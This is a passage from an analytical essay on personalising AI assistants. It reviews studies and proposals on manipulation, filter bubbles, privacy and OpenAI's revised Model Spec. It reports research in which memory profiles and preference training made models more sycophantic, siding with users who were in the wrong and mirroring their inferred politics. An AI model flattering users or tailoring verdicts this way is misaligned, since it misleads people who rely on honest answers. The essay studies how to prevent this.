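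Gârbacea replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. She cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. That is a fair criticism of pooled models, but it doesn't answer the objection, because bland output doesn't exploit anyone's particular weaknesses. How much worse tailored persuasion would be depends on how well it works and who controls it. Gârbacea measures neither, yet concludes that the risks are manageable and the drawbacks of refusing to personalise are "certain and ongoing". Readable profiles and a right to delete them would help with honest mistakes but would do less against a company that profits from the persuasion, so the independent audits the paper calls for are the more important safeguard.

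The evidence on filter bubbles is thinner. A personalised assistant might keep confirming what a user believes, and it could affect both which news she sees and how she understands it. Gârbacea and Kirk et al. both argue this mainly by analogy with social media and recommender systems, so the size of the effect for assistants is unknown. Gârbacea would have models satisfy users while still giving them a minimum of exposure to other views. Deciding which views count would give the developer a good deal of influence over what people read.

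Limits on a model's behaviour can't fully protect privacy, because the data alone can cause harm. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from seemingly innocuous preferences about style and content. One suggested remedy is differential privacy, which adds noise so that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its data. This can protect the people whose choices train the shared parts of a system, but it can't work for a user vector or a written profile, which is meant to describe one person.

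### Fitting a user and agreeing with one

Sycophancy is the harm closest to personalisation, since both involve giving people what they like. One way to tell them apart is to keep the evidence fixed and change only what the user hopes to hear. The model may adapt its tone, length and examples, but it should give the same verdict. Facts about the user can still change the verdict when they are relevant evidence. For example, a medicine may be safe for one user and dangerous for another who is pregnant, so the model should tell them different things.

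Preference training reinforces flattery in the same way as brevity, because its formula doesn't distinguish between preferences a model should adapt to and those it shouldn't. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings increased sycophancy even in the pooled model.

Information in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students asked it whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile generated from them, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts.

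The conflicts came from Reddit forum posts, and readers there had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

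| Model | No context | With the user's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini sided with the user about 75% of the time, up from 30%. The profile contained less information than the conversations it summarised, so the amount the model knew about the user can't explain the difference. The cause was probably the instruction to personalise the answer that came with the profile, as Jain and colleagues suggest. Giving the models a stranger's profile with the same instruction would have tested this.

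Some of the increase wasn't personal at all. The researchers also filled the prompt with unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, which contained nothing about the student. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. (Llama wrote gibberish with many of the longer contexts, and the researchers excluded those cases.)

The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain. The regression's estimates strictly describe its reference group, the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. Differences between groups weren't statistically significant, but eight people are very few. The study also used its own simple memory system because the companies' systems weren't available to test. GPT 5.1's result suggests that context doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. So does Litvak and Liu's experiment, in which facts about the person made all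 five models less sycophantic. Those facts were relevant to the request, whereas a general profile may contain nothing useful about a quarrel over eating habits.

Mirroring of political views, by contrast, was greater when a model could infer the student's politics more accurately. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the conversations revealed nothing. Claude's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for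 71%.

An explanation of a single policy isn't false just because the reader likes the policy. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when a model mirrors a user's views too much is a value judgement. Testing the model's verdict doesn't help when a request has no correct one, so developers also need rules about the subjects on which a model should adapt to the user.

### Two proposals for limits

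In the 2024 paper that defined personalised alignment, Kirk and colleagues list its benefits and risks for individuals and for society. Many of the risks come from the benefits. People may come to depend on a more useful assistant, and may confide too much in a more empathetic one. Other risks affect some people more than others. The people whom the default serves worst must work hardest to correct it, and those without access gain nothing. Learning from users' behaviour makes profiling more likely, while learning from their explicit ratings does more to reinforce narrow tastes. Kirk and colleagues don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, so their list can help check a design but not decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

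One proposal limits personalization in three tiers, and a lower tier can't override a higher one. The law forbids some things, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules. Users control whatever is left, which might include reading level, style and what the model remembers.

This still leaves open what rules the companies should set. Kirk and colleagues expect those rules to differ, for example on whether a user may fit a model to far-right or far-left values. They also expect personalisation to help companies stand out from competitors, which would give each company a reason to loosen its rules.

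Gârbacea instead divides behaviour by subject:

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive subjects, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The stated principle is that behaviour that affects other people should stay universal, while behaviour that mainly affects the user can adapt. The table doesn't follow from that principle, because an assistant that tells Tom something false about his own medicine harms Tom himself. The better reason for keeping facts fixed is that Tom asked because he wanted to know, and a false answer defeats that purpose.

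The categories also overlap. Length is a matter of style, but shortening an answer can affect its substance if it removes the warning about carbon monoxide. A workable rule would be to decide first what the answer must contain and then let the user's preferences shape the wording. Cahyono's more successful remedy worked this way.

### What OpenAI lets users change

OpenAI's Model Spec is a detailed public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The rules have five levels of authority, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one.

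| Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any instruction in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, for example according to the user's age |
| Developer | The developer of an application |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | The user, explicitly or through clear context |

A preference the model inferred can therefore change only guidelines. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible to be guidelines, to give users freedom and avoid paternalism. The update also removed most detailed rules on style and left those choices to the user's preferences.

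Objectivity has stronger protection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that she wants to hear it. This rule addresses a pattern that Jain and colleagues found, in which a model's explanations moved towards students' politics once it could infer them.

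*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article by KIberblick, describes several rules from the Model Spec's new section on memory. The model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a standing preference, or use information just because it is available. Inferred preferences never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The model shouldn't bring private details into settings where they don't belong, so if a user has mentioned her pregnancy, it must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed. If models followed these rules, they would have avoided many of the failures in the memory experiments by Liang and colleagues.

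OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. The Spec also sets a very demanding rule that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. A user could find out only by seeing both answers.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version broadly similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. He also contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for an outsider to check, but character may matter more where two rules conflict, as in the cases below.

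### Four hard cases

A novelist tells her assistant to give her only praise. Under both proposals, she can choose the tone, and the assistant can honestly comply by describing only what works in a chapter, because she knows she asked for a one-sided list. A month later, she asks whether the book is ready to send to agents. Some answers to that question are better than others, and her preference for encouragement shouldn't decide which one she gets. If the middle third drags, the assistant has to tell her, though it can do so gently.

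Storing the novelist's request for kindness could bias the model's verdicts on her work, as similar notes did with users' poems in experiments by Liang and colleagues. A developer should therefore record that the request applies to feedback on drafts, and test whether the model's verdicts change when the note is present.

The two proposals can disagree when, for example, a patient asks for answers about his medicines without caveats. Gârbacea would keep safety-critical information the same whatever the user prefers. Kirk and colleagues note that Mill's harm principle could permit any personalisation that harms nobody else, and here the person at risk is the patient himself. If no law settles the question, the company would decide under their tiers.

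Separating the kinds of caveats resolves much of the conflict. The patient has probably read "consult your doctor" many times, so the assistant can drop it. But if his new painkiller interacts with his blood thinner, the assistant should say so once, in a sentence, and then leave the decision to him, because he can't knowingly refuse a warning about a danger he hasn't heard of. Someone who asks not to hear survival statistics knows what kind of information she is refusing and may have good reasons, so the assistant should leave the statistics out until she asks for them.

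A partisan wants confirmation that her side is right about immigration. If she asks for the strongest case for stricter limits, the assistant can write it, as it would for her opponent. If she asks whether immigration raises crime, the assistant should give both of them the same answer, though the examples and tone may differ. The Spec bans the assistant from inferring which perspective a user wants, and that rule works well for both requests.

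A user may ask for her own side's case every day for a year. Each request is legitimate, but together they could produce the filter bubble that critics fear. Adding the opposing case each time would give her the unwanted lectures that OpenAI's rules warn against, according to 日本時事新聞. Gârbacea points out that many people would prefer not to live in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn this preference too. The assistant could ask her once whether she wants to see the best objections, and remember the answer. If she declines, it should still correct factual errors, but it has no good claim to manage what she reads.

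In the last case, a user wants to change a habit that the assistant has learned to expect. Marta has chosen short drafts fifty times, and now she tells the assistant that she is trying to explain her reasons to colleagues more fully. If the assistant counted this as one more example, 50 out of 51 would still favour short drafts. It has to treat her statement as an instruction that overrides the record. Otherwise it will keep making her old habit the easy option, which is the form of value lock-in that Gârbacea describes.

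On a busy Tuesday, Marta asks for a short draft again. OpenAI's rules include a similar example, reported by 日本時事新聞, in which a user who once asked the assistant not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The recommended response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether she would rather wait before deciding, because ordering the cake would ignore her earlier request and refusing would give that request too much weight. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI explains more generally that the model may help a user reflect but shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

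Answering one question takes Marta a few seconds, but if she makes an exception every day, the question becomes nagging, and the example gives no guidance on when the assistant should stop asking. If the assistant keeps learning from her choices, it will also treat each exception as new evidence that she prefers short drafts. The developer could stop it from learning from the lengths she chooses while she is trying to change. But then it wouldn't notice if she had given up, so after a few weeks it should ask whether she still wants the longer drafts.
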